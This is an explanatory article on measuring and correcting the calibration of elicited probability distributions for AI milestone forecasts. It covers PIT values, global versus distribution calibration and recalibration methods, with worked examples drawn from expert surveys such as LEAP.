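# Calibration of elicited probability distributions for forecasts of AI milestones

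## What an elicited distribution is and what calibration measures

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. If the outcome is a number or a date, the full forecast is a probability distribution. One common way to get such a distribution for the future of artificial intelligence is to ask AI researchers, experienced forecasters or members of the public for it. Statisticians call the result an elicited distribution. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. This definition is clear for yes/no events, but it has at least two meanings for distributions, and a set of forecasts can satisfy one but not the other.

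### Two questions and their curves

Two questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, are examples of what forecasters answer. One, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is a level question, meaning a question about the value of some measure on a set date. In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach by the end of that year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of the problems when the survey opened.

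The other is a date question, about when an event will happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the year in which they expected more than half of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost.

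| Probability that the outcome is at or below the entry | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Year of agreement on AGI, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | anything under 19% | before the survey |
| 25% | 23.3% | 2039 |
| 50% | 31% | 2050 |
| 75% | 41.3% | 2065 |
| 100% | 100% | 2099 |

Each column traces a cumulative curve. The horizontal axis shows the possible scores (or years), and the curve's height at each one is the probability that the outcome is at or below it. The curve starts at zero, never goes down, and ends at one. The FrontierMath curve stays at zero until 19% because a record cannot get worse. Murphy and colleagues raised any answer under 19% to 19%.

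Each of the middle figures is a median across experts, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. A column therefore may not match anyone's beliefs, but we can treat it as a single forecaster's answers while learning the vocabulary.

The AGI column is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by the end of the century. The remaining 20% is the probability that the panel agrees later or never. This moves the year of even odds from 2050 to around 2057. Forecasts of dates generally have to allow for the event never happening, whereas a benchmark will have some best score at the end of the year.

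### Reading the curve

A **quantile** is the value below which the forecaster puts a given share of the probability. The 75% quantile of the FrontierMath forecast is 41.3%, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 31%. To find a quantile, start from a height on the curve and read off the score or year underneath. (The unconditional AGI forecast has no 90% quantile before 2100, because its curve never gets that high.)

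The **density** is the steepness of the curve, meaning how much probability the forecaster assigns per point of score or per year. Between scores of 23.3% and 31%, the FrontierMath curve rises 25 percentage points over 7.7 points of score, an average of about 3.2% per point. Between 31% and 41.3%, the average falls to about 2.4%. The familiar hump with tails is a plot of the density, which contains the same information as the cumulative curve.

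Two quantiles bound an **interval**. The central 50% interval for the benchmark score runs from 23.3% to 41.3%, with a quarter of the probability on each side. For AGI, given arrival before 2100, the central 50% interval runs from 2039 to 2065. A central 90% interval would need the 5% and 95% quantiles. LEAP's FrontierMath question did not include those, so estimating them requires an assumption about the shape of the tails.

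Once the outcome is known, we can calculate the **PIT value** (probability integral transform), which is the height of the cumulative curve at that outcome. If *F* is the curve and *y* the outcome, the PIT value is *F*(*y*). If the best FrontierMath score had been 31%, the PIT value would be 0.5. At 36% it would be about 0.62, using a straight line between the two nearest points in the table. A PIT value near 1 means that the outcome was high compared with what the forecaster expected, and a value near 0 means that it was low. PIT values are useful because they have no units, so forecasts of a benchmark score and a year can be put on the same scale from 0 to 1.

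Until its event happens, a date forecast has only a lower bound on its PIT value. If 2039 ends without a majority of the panel agreeing on AGI, for example, the PIT value on the unconditional curve will be above 0.20.

**Sharpness** is how concentrated the distribution is, whatever the outcome. The experts' central 50% interval on FrontierMath was 18 points wide for the end of 2025, 32 points for the end of 2027 and about 41 points for the end of 2030, so their forecasts became less sharp the further they looked ahead, as one would hope. The public's forecast for 2025 was sharper than the experts', with an interval of 15 points (from 20% to 35%), but sharpness alone does not make a forecast better.

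### Two ways of asking

LEAP got the FrontierMath curve by fixing probabilities (25%, 50% and 75%) and asking for the score that goes with each. A survey can also fix a value or a year and ask for a probability, as LEAP did with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved when the survey went out. Panelists gave the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert answered 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

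Both methods elicit points on a cumulative probability curve. In one, the forecaster gives the year by which the milestone has a stated probability of having occurred. In the other, the forecaster gives the probability that it will have occurred by a stated year. A perfectly consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same curve under both methods, but real respondents' answers often do not.

The two kinds of answer need different scoring rules. For probabilities, LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". For quantiles it uses a rule with lopsided penalties. At the 25% quantile, each point of overestimate costs three times as much as each point of underestimate, so a forecaster expects to lose least by naming a value that the outcome will fall below one time in four. Both rules are *proper*: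 in expectation, nobody can do better than to report what they believe. (Large prizes for the top few can spoil this, since they reward bold answers.)

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, submit an entire density over a range, plus one probability that the outcome lands below the range and one that it lands above. The total probability must be one. Both quantiles and probabilities can then be read directly off the curve, without guessing what lies between separate points. However, users have to specify a lot of detail, and they may not have a considered view about all of it.

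### Who collects these forecasts

Most of the published distributions for AI milestones come from four places.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences several times since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do particular tasks, or all tasks. Some respondents are given fixed years and estimate the probability for each, while others are given fixed probabilities and estimate the years.

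Metaculus has thousands of forecasters, who can revise their predictions while a question is open. It combines these predictions into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. Its AI questions include both yes/no questions and questions about quantities or dates.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The questions ranged from human extinction to AI benchmark scores a few years ahead.

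The same institute started LEAP in June 2025. Its first three surveys included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

### Calibration for yes/no events

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a probability of 70% happened, and the same match holds for every other probability they used. As a formula, P(event | forecast = *s*) = *s* for every stated probability *s*.

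The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. When the forecast was between 20% and 29%, it rained 7 times out of 31 (23%), so those forecasts were about right. When the forecast was between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times out of 15 (53%), so those forecasts were a little low, although one fewer rainy day among the 15 would have made the figure 47%.

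Whoever makes a calibration table has to decide which forecasts to treat as the same. Forecasts of 41% and 48%, for example, share a bin only if the bins are wide enough, such as ten points. Silva Filho and colleagues show that very wide bins hide errors, while very narrow ones contain too few forecasts to give a reliable frequency.

Good calibration doesn't by itself show that a forecaster knows much about which events will happen. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 90% for half of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other half, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second separates likely events from unlikely ones and so has an average Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first (lower is better). The second forecaster's probabilities are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. The questions limit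 how sharp a calibrated forecaster can be. Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a Brier score near 0.25 when the events are close to coin flips given what anyone could know. A poor score therefore doesn't by itself show poor calibration.

### What counts as the same forecast

To check the calibration of single probabilities, we collect the occasions on which a forecaster gave the same probability and see how often the event happened. This is harder with distributions, because two of them can match in one respect and differ in another. For example, two forecasters might agree that the median FrontierMath score is 31%, while one has a 50% interval from 29% to 33% and the other has one from 20% to 60%. They agree about the median but clearly disagree about the chance of a score above 50%.

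A forecaster who gives a 75% quantile claims that the outcome has a 75% chance of falling at or below it. An expert whose 75% quantile for FrontierMath is 41.3% and an expert whose 75% quantile for AGI is 2065 are making the same kind of claim about different outcomes.

Calibration can be defined globally or locally. Forecasts meet the looser, global definition, *global quantile calibration*, if for every *p*, a share *p* of all outcomes falls below the stated *p* quantile. They meet the stricter, local definition, *distribution calibration*, if, among all the occasions on which a forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Statisticians call this auto-calibration.

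For yes/no events the standards mostly agree, because the whole distribution is one number. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, note that many of the weaker standards coincide with auto-calibration when the outcome has only two values. With more possible outcomes the standards differ, and the strictest becomes hard to check. For example, the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025, whose quantiles include 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, appeared only once. The local reading puts it in a group of its own unless the evaluator treats similar forecasts as equal, whereas the global reading can group it with any other quantile forecasts, such as those about electricity use or robotaxis.

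Under both readings, calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. A FrontierMath score of 60% at the end of 2025 would have looked bad for the experts, but they had given a 25% probability to scores above 41.3%, and events with that probability happen often. A score of exactly 31% would not have shown that they were well calibrated either, because a far wider distribution with the same median would also have had a PIT value of 0.5. A single outcome could prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast had given it no probability at all. Adding more experts to the panel doesn't help, because the FrontierMath question still has only one outcome.

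## Global calibration of quantiles

We can write global quantile calibration as a single condition. If *Y* is the outcome and *F*⁻¹(*p*) is the stated *p* quantile, then

P(*Y* ≤ *F*⁻¹(*p*)) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1.

Both *Y* and *F* change from one forecast to the next, and the probability is taken over a random choice of forecast from the series and its outcome. Machine-learning researchers often call this "quantile calibration", but statisticians use that name for a stricter standard.

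Correct quantiles imply correct intervals. If 25% of outcomes fall at or below the 25% quantile and 75% at or below the 75% quantile, then half fall in between, so the central 50% intervals have 50% coverage. But intervals can have the right coverage even when the quantiles are wrong. If half of the outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 50% intervals and the rest all fall above them, then no outcomes fall below the 25% quantile and only half fall at or below the 75% quantile.

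### The same condition in PIT values

For a continuous forecast, an outcome is at or below the stated *p* quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below *p*. For example, any FrontierMath score under 41.3%, the experts' 75% quantile, has a PIT value below 0.75. So we can rewrite the condition as

P(*F*(*Y*) ≤ *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1.

A quantity that falls at or below *p* with probability *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed on that interval. Global quantile calibration is therefore equivalent to having uniform PIT values, a property statisticians call "probabilistic calibration". *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proves the long-run version of this equivalence, assuming the outcomes don't depend on each other too strongly.

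The equivalence holds in only one direction when the curve has jumps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to a benchmark record staying exactly where it is, and it does stay there. The curve jumps from 0 to 0.3 at that score, so any number in between could serve as the PIT value. The usual solution, which Resin and colleagues adopt, is to draw a number at random from that range. With jumps, the quantile condition requires that at most a share *p* of outcomes fall strictly below the stated *p* quantile and at least a share *p* fall at or below it. Uniform randomised PIT values guarantee both requirements, but Resin and colleagues construct forecasts that meet them without uniform PIT values.

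### Reading a PIT histogram

A PIT histogram shows how many PIT values fall into each of several equal-width bins. With ten bins and calibrated forecasts, each bin should hold about a tenth of the values. If the counts are uneven, their pattern hints at how the forecasts are miscalibrated.

A slope in the bars means the forecasts were biased. If the bars rise to the right, too many outcomes landed in the upper part of their forecast distributions, so the forecasts were too low (or too early, for questions about dates). If the bars fall to the right, the forecasts were too high or too late.

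A U-shaped PIT histogram usually means that the intervals were too narrow, so outcomes fell too often in the tails, where the PIT value is close to 0 or 1. A hump in the middle means that the intervals were too wide, so outcomes fell near the median more often than the forecaster expected.

Gneiting and colleagues say that U-shaped PIT histograms "often" come from forecasts that are too narrow. The same shape can also appear when half of a forecaster's curves are far too high and the other half far too low, because the PIT values then pile up at both ends. Widening all the intervals would flatten this histogram but wouldn't correct the bias in either half.

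Histograms work best with a lot of data. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate to plot the share of PIT values at or below *p* against *p*. Calibrated forecasts give a line close to the diagonal. Where the line runs below the diagonal, fewer outcomes fell at or below the stated quantile than the forecaster claimed.

### Relabelling the quantiles

This plot also suggests a way to correct future forecasts. The idea is an old one for yes/no events. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes it as a common suggestion and gives a 1958 work by Cox as an example: if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, perhaps we should read "30%" as 20%. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, do the same for whole distributions. Their algorithm has four steps:

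1. For each past forecast, calculate the PIT value of the outcome.
2. For each of these PIT values, calculate the share of all the PIT values that are at or below it.
3. Fit an increasing function *R* to the resulting pairs. This is the recalibration map. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down and assumes nothing else about its shape.
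4. In each new forecast, replace every cumulative probability *F*(*y*) with *R*(*F*(*y*)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below their stated 95% quantiles, then *R*(0.95) = 0.80. Recalibration changes the probabilities attached to a forecast's values but not the values themselves, so a new forecast's stated 95% quantile becomes its 80% quantile.

*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) gives a short proof that this works. Suppose *R* is exactly the cumulative distribution function of the forecaster's PIT values. After the correction, an outcome's PIT value is *R*(*F*(*Y*)). This is at most *p* when *F*(*Y*) is at most *R*⁻¹(*p*), which happens with probability *R*(*R*⁻¹(*p*)) = *p*. So the corrected PIT values are uniform.

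Nobody knows *R* exactly. Dheur and Ben Taieb describe a version of the map, learned from *N* separate forecasts, that gets every level right to within about 1/(*N* + 1). With 40 past forecasts, that is about 2.4 percentage points. But the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of 40 that one might have drawn, and the map from any particular set can be much further off.

In the original experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated machine-learning models, not human forecasters. They tested two kinds of model on eight standard datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples each. Calibration error, measured as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies, fell in 14 of the 16 cases and rose slightly in the other two. On a task of estimating depth from images, it fell from 0.055 to 0.024. In a forecast of daily grocery sales, the original 90% intervals missed most of the outcomes,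 while the recalibrated ones contained about 90%. Researchers have since tried several refinements. Dheur and Ben Taieb, for example, build the map into the training of the model and report better predictions across 57 datasets.

Recalibration assumes that future errors will look like past ones. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that it can make a quantile worse if there is too little data or if the data change. For example, a panel of human forecasters that learns its forecasts have been too low may start to raise them, and a map fitted to the old forecasts would then correct the same error twice.

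### An example with forty AI forecasts

Suppose that a panel has made 40 forecasts of benchmark scores, all now resolved, and gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for each. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stated quantile | Outcomes we would expect below it | Outcomes that fell below it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 30% |
| 90% | 36 | 28 | 70% |

At every level, fewer outcomes fell below the quantile than the panel claimed, so the forecasts were too low. The intervals from the 10% to the 90% quantile should have contained 32 of the 40 outcomes, but they contained 26. Of the 14 misses, 2 were below the interval and 12 were above it. Coverage alone would have shown that the intervals contained too few outcomes, but not that nearly all of the misses were above them.

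We can't carry out the first step of the algorithm exactly, because three quantiles don't determine a PIT value. For the 12 highest outcomes, we know only that the PIT value was between 0.9 and 1. But we can estimate three points on the recalibration map: *R*(0.1) = 0.05, *R*(0.5) = 0.30 and *R*(0.9) = 0.70. These estimates are rough, since they come from only 40 outcomes, but we'll take them at face value.

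The panel makes a new forecast, for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Its 10% quantile is 40 points, its median is 55 and its 90% quantile is 75. After relabelling, 40 becomes the 5% quantile, 55 becomes the 30% quantile and 75 becomes the 70% quantile. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a corrected 10% quantile of 43 and a corrected median of 65, ten points higher than the panel's own.

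The corrected 90% quantile is harder to find because it must be above 75, and the panel gave no information about that range. We first have to guess the shape of the map between 0.9 and 1. A straight line would put the corrected 90% quantile at the panel's original 96.7% quantile, which nobody asked the panel for, so we also have to guess the shape of the panel's upper tail. The result is about 84 points if the tail looks like that of a bell curve, and about 92 if the remaining probability is spread evenly between 75 and 100. We can't tell from the 40 forecasts which guess is better.

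This is unfortunate because the panel did worst in the upper tail. More data would not entirely solve the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that forecasts can meet the usual standards of calibration overall and still be wrong about extreme outcomes. They also note that methods for recalibrating tails did not yet exist.

After relabelling, the original 40 forecasts would match the observed frequencies at all three points, but only because those same forecasts produced the map, so testing the map requires new forecasts. The map also adjusts every forecast in the same way, so it can't correct errors that differ from one kind of forecast to another.

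### Passing with the wrong distributions

Gneiting and colleagues use a simulation to show how little we can conclude from uniform PIT values. In each round, the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can think of μ as the current state of the atmosphere. The simulation then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster observes μ and states this second distribution.

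A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. This forecaster is globally calibrated but has much wider intervals. The AI equivalent would be someone who knows the distribution of one-year gains in benchmark scores and gives it as the forecast for every benchmark, without looking at any of them.

The "unfocused" forecaster observes μ but then tosses a coin. The forecast is an equal mixture of the correct curve and a copy of it shifted by one unit, up on heads and down on tails. The PIT values are exactly uniform even though every forecast is wrong.

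The stated median, for example, is half a unit too high on heads and half a unit too low on tails. The outcome therefore falls below it 69% of the time on heads and 31% of the time on tails, which averages to 50%.

The same cancellation happens at every level. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, with all values measured relative to μ. On heads, the stated *p* quantile is the number *x* for which ½[Φ(*x*) + Φ(*x* − 1)] = *p*. On tails, the forecast is the same mixture moved down by one unit, so its *p* quantile is *x* − 1. The outcome falls below the heads quantile with probability Φ(*x*) and below the tails quantile with probability Φ(*x* − 1). These probabilities average to *p* by the definition of *x*. For the 90% quantile, the true frequencies are about 97% on heads and 83% on tails.

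Gneiting and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds with these three forecasters and a fourth from earlier work by Hamill. Hamill's forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One is always too high, one is always too low, and one gives curves that are too wide. The students' combined PIT values aren't exactly uniform, but the error at any level is at most about a third of a percentage point.

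| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The penalty in the last column is the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold for the outcome. It identifies the ideal forecaster, which coverage and PIT histograms fail to do.

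Choosing the sharpest of the globally calibrated forecasters works for this table, but not in general. Gneiting and colleagues also construct globally calibrated forecasts that are sharper, on average, than the true distributions.

I would expect something like Hamill's students to be quite common in forecasts about AI.

A series that mixes the forecasts of optimists and pessimists can look calibrated because their errors cancel, even if no individual forecast deserves much trust.

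### Passing with no knowledge at all

The unfocused forecaster knows the state of the atmosphere, but Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster of yes/no events can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject.

"Asymptotic Calibration" (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against nature. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain, and nature decides whether it rains. Calibration here has its usual meaning for yes/no events. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will lose, because nature can make it rain exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. But if the forecaster picks each probability partly at random, and nature can't see the random draw in advance, the forecaster wins in the sense that the stated probabilities come as close as we like to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever nature does.

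Foster and Vohra's proof in *Calibration* (2011) starts with an easier game, in which nature must announce its strategy first. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and state it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. These forecasts are calibrated, apart from a small rounding error. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, the minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who randomises can do just as well without the announcement. So there must be a method that works against every possible sequence of weather, even for a forecaster who knows no meteorology.

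The 1998 result applies directly to a single threshold, such as whether the best score on each of a series of benchmarks will exceed 50%, but it doesn't by itself produce whole distributions with correct quantiles at every level. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) extends it to whole distributions for outcomes within a bounded range. The extension covers global quantile calibration and, with some smoothing, distribution calibration, although the calculations are sometimes very hard. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts. For yes/no events, *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that this rate is tight in general.

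Methods that achieve calibration without knowledge of the subject require many rounds, with each outcome known before the next forecast is made. People who forecast AI milestones rarely get such feedback. An expert who answers questions about 2027, 2030 and 2040 in one sitting has to answer all of them before learning how any turned out. The existence of these methods doesn't imply that calibrated forecasters are ignorant, or that a few dozen good forecasts could easily have come from such a method.

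Unfortunately, global quantile calibration has a loophole that requires neither feedback nor a long series. Take ten benchmarks whose scores are certain to land strictly between 0 and 100, and give these quantiles, assigning the questions to the rows at random:

| Number of questions | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
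| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of every ten outcomes, one will fall below its 10% quantile, five below their medians, and nine below their 90% quantiles. The forecaster has matched all three levels without knowing what any of the benchmarks measures. These answers would score very badly under a proper scoring rule, and anyone who looked at the four rows separately would also judge them harshly.

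## Local calibration of the whole distribution

The trick with the ten benchmarks stops working once someone sorts the forecasts by their content. On the four questions where the forecaster gave quantiles of 0, 0 and 100, no outcome falls below the stated median, although half of them should. Distribution calibration applies this kind of sorting to whole distributions. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, define it as

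p(*Y* = *y* | *S* = *s*) = *s*(*y*) for every distribution *s* and every outcome *y*.

*S* is the density that the forecaster issues, which changes from question to question, and *Y* is the outcome. The left side is the density of outcomes on only the questions where the forecaster issues *s*. Suppose an expert issues the same bell curve for many different benchmarks, with a mean of 31% and a standard deviation of 10 points. For the equation to hold, the scores on those benchmarks have to follow that curve, whatever happens on the expert's other questions.

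Song and colleagues modelled this definition on the one for yes/no events. Global quantile calibration doesn't condition on *S* = *s*, so it only constrains the average over all forecasts.

Eight years earlier, Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, had stated the same condition for cumulative curves and called it auto-calibration: *F*(*x*) = *G*(*x* | *F*), where *G*(*x* | *F*) is the probability of an outcome at or below *x* given that the forecaster issues *F*. This version is slightly more general because it also covers curves with jumps, such as a forecast that puts positive probability on a benchmark record staying exactly where it is. According to Resin and colleagues, no stronger kind of calibration is possible if the evaluator looks only at forecasts and outcomes.

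We have to sort forecasts by the whole distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, illustrate this with the ideal forecaster from the weather simulation, whose forecasts have mean μ and variance 1. Sorting these forecasts by variance alone puts them all in one group, where the outcomes have a variance of 2 because μ varies as well. The forecaster has made no error, since the outcomes have a variance of 1 among occasions with the same forecast mean and variance.

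### Why it implies global calibration

Choose any probability *p* and any distribution *s* that the forecaster sometimes issues, and let *q* be the *p* quantile of *s*. On the occasions when the forecaster issues *s*, the outcomes follow *s*, so

P(*Y* ≤ *q* | *S* = *s*) = the area under *s* to the left of *q* = *p*.

The quantile *q* varies between distributions, but the probability is always *p*. Averaging this probability over all the distributions therefore also gives *p*, which is the condition for global quantile calibration.

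We can also average at a fixed score *y* instead of a fixed probability. When a locally calibrated forecaster issues the curve *F*, outcomes fall at or below *y* with probability *F*(*y*), so over all occasions the probability of an outcome at or below *y* equals the average of *F*(*y*). Statisticians call this marginal calibration. Tsyplakov (2013) notes in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts* that local calibration implies both marginal calibration and uniform PIT values, but neither of those implies the other.

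The proof doesn't work backwards. Knowing that some probabilities average to *p* tells us nothing about whether each of them equals *p*.

### Two benchmarks whose errors cancel

Suppose a forecaster answers equal numbers of questions about mature and new benchmarks. For mature benchmarks, the forecaster always gives a uniform distribution from 20 to 60, but the scores turn out to be uniform from 20 to 40. For new benchmarks, the forecast is always uniform from 40 to 80, but the scores turn out to be uniform from 60 to 80.

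On a mature benchmark, the score *y* is uniform from 20 to 40, so its PIT value, (*y* − 20)/40, is uniform from 0 to 0.5. On a new benchmark, *y* is uniform from 60 to 80, so its PIT value, (*y* − 40)/40, is uniform from 0.5 to 1. Since the two kinds of benchmark are equally common, the pooled PIT values are uniform from 0 to 1, and the forecaster is globally calibrated at every level.

| Stated quantile | Mature: score | Mature: outcomes below | New: score | New: outcomes below | All outcomes below |
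|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 20% | 44 | 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 30 | 50% | 50 | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 40 | 100% | 60 | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 50 | 100% | 70 | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 56 | 100% | 76 | 80% | 90% |

Scores on mature benchmarks never exceed the stated median, while scores on new benchmarks always do. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) warns that a model can meet the global standard while predicting the true distribution very poorly, and this example is close to the worst case.

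The recalibration map from the previous section leaves every forecast unchanged, because the pooled PIT values are already uniform and so *R*(*p*) = *p*. Checking the coverage of central intervals separately for each kind of benchmark doesn't reveal the problem either. For mature benchmarks, the central 50% interval runs from 30 to 50 and contains the half of the scores between 30 and 40, so its coverage is correct. Coverage is also correct for new benchmarks and for central intervals of any other level.

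Sorting the forecasts by issued distribution and building a separate map for each group would fix the problem. For mature benchmarks, the map is *R*(*p*) = 2*p* up to *p* = 0.5 and 1 above that. For new ones, it is 0 up to *p* = 0.5 and 2*p* − 1 above that. The corrected forecasts are uniform from 20 to 40 for mature benchmarks and from 60 to 80 for new ones. They match the true distributions and are half as wide as the original forecasts.

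The error matters to anyone who uses the forecasts one at a time. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule for acting on a probability, which sets the threshold at 4/(4 + 1) = 80% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The forecast always gives scores above 60 on new benchmarks a probability of 50%, so someone using this threshold would never prepare for them and would be wrong every time. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%, and someone preparing for scores above 40 on mature benchmarks would prepare every time for something that never happens.

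This forecaster does fail marginal calibration, because each forecast gives a 50% probability to scores between 40 and 60 and no score ever lands there. But marginal calibration and uniform PIT values together still do not guarantee local calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured this, and Gneiting and Resin proved it with an example that I have adapted to a benchmark scored in three bands. In this example, the forecaster issues three distributions equally often, and the probability within each band is spread evenly.

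| Stated: 20–40 / 40–60 / 60–80 | Actual: 20–40 / 40–60 / 60–80 |
|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 10% / 40% |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 80% / 10% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but marginal calibration holds because each band gets a third of the stated probability on average and a third of the outcomes. The PIT values are also uniform. For example, outcomes fall below the 25% quantile 25%, 10% and 40% of the time for the three distributions, which averages to 25%.

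### What log loss adds

Local calibration has a direct connection with how well forecasts score. The log loss of a forecast is −ln *s*(*y*), where *s*(*y*) is the density that the forecaster gave to the outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. (Only differences in log loss mean anything, because changing the units of *y* shifts every value by the same amount.)

Let *p*(*y* | *s*) be the true density of the outcomes when the forecaster issues *s*. We can write

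−ln *s*(*y*) = ln [*p*(*y* | *s*) / *s*(*y*)] − ln *p*(*y* | *s*).

Averaging both sides over all forecasts and outcomes splits the expected log loss into two terms. The average of ln [*p*(*y* | *s*) / *s*(*y*)] is the *calibration loss*. For each *s*, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the stated one, which is the extra log loss expected from stating *s* instead of the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The average of −ln *p*(*y* | *s*) is the *refinement loss*, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who sees the forecast and knows how often each outcome follows it.

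In the two-benchmark example, the forecast density at every outcome is 1/40, so the log loss is always ln 40, or about 3.69. The true distributions are 20 points wide, which gives a refinement loss of ln 20, about 3.00. The remaining ln 2, about 0.69, is calibration loss, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated in the global sense.

Refinement loss depends only on which questions get the same distribution, not on the numbers in that distribution. Once a forecaster has sorted the benchmarks into two groups, anyone who knows the past scores in each group can remove all of the calibration loss without understanding the benchmarks. Reducing the refinement loss is harder because it takes new information about which benchmarks will score higher than others. I think the best argument for caring about local calibration is that the loss it removes can be avoided without that new information.

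Tsyplakov derives the split for any proper scoring rule, not only log loss. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, list the terms for the continuous ranked probability score and the quantile loss.

Tsyplakov shows that the sharpest of several locally calibrated forecasters is also the best, provided that the measure of sharpness is derived from the scoring rule. As we saw, this isn't always true of globally calibrated forecasters. Locally calibrated forecasters all have zero calibration loss, so their expected scores differ only in how concentrated their distributions are. Tsyplakov doubts that this result is of much practical use, because perfect local calibration may be unattainable and a proper scoring rule already accounts for both calibration and sharpness.

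### A correction that depends on the forecast

We can rarely build a separate recalibration map for every distribution, because each one needs its own group of outcomes, as Marx and Kuleshov point out. Song and colleagues address this by using outcomes from similar forecasts. Their method, GP-Beta, replaces the single recalibration map with one that changes gradually with the forecast's mean and variance.

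Each individual map comes from a family with three parameters, *a*, *b* and *c*:

*R*(*q*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* ln *q* − *b* ln(1 − *q*) + *c*))),

where *q* is a stated cumulative probability. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this leaves *q* unchanged. Keeping *a* = *b* = 1 and changing *c* multiplies the odds by e^*c*. If *c* is ln 4, for example, a stated median has its odds raised from 1:1 to 4:1 and becomes the 80% quantile, which moves the whole distribution down. A negative *c* moves it up. Values of *a* and *b* above 1 make the distribution narrower, values below 1 make it wider, and unequal values skew it. On our two benchmarks, a good fit would have a positive *c* for forecasts with a mean of 40 and a negative *c* for those with a mean of 60.

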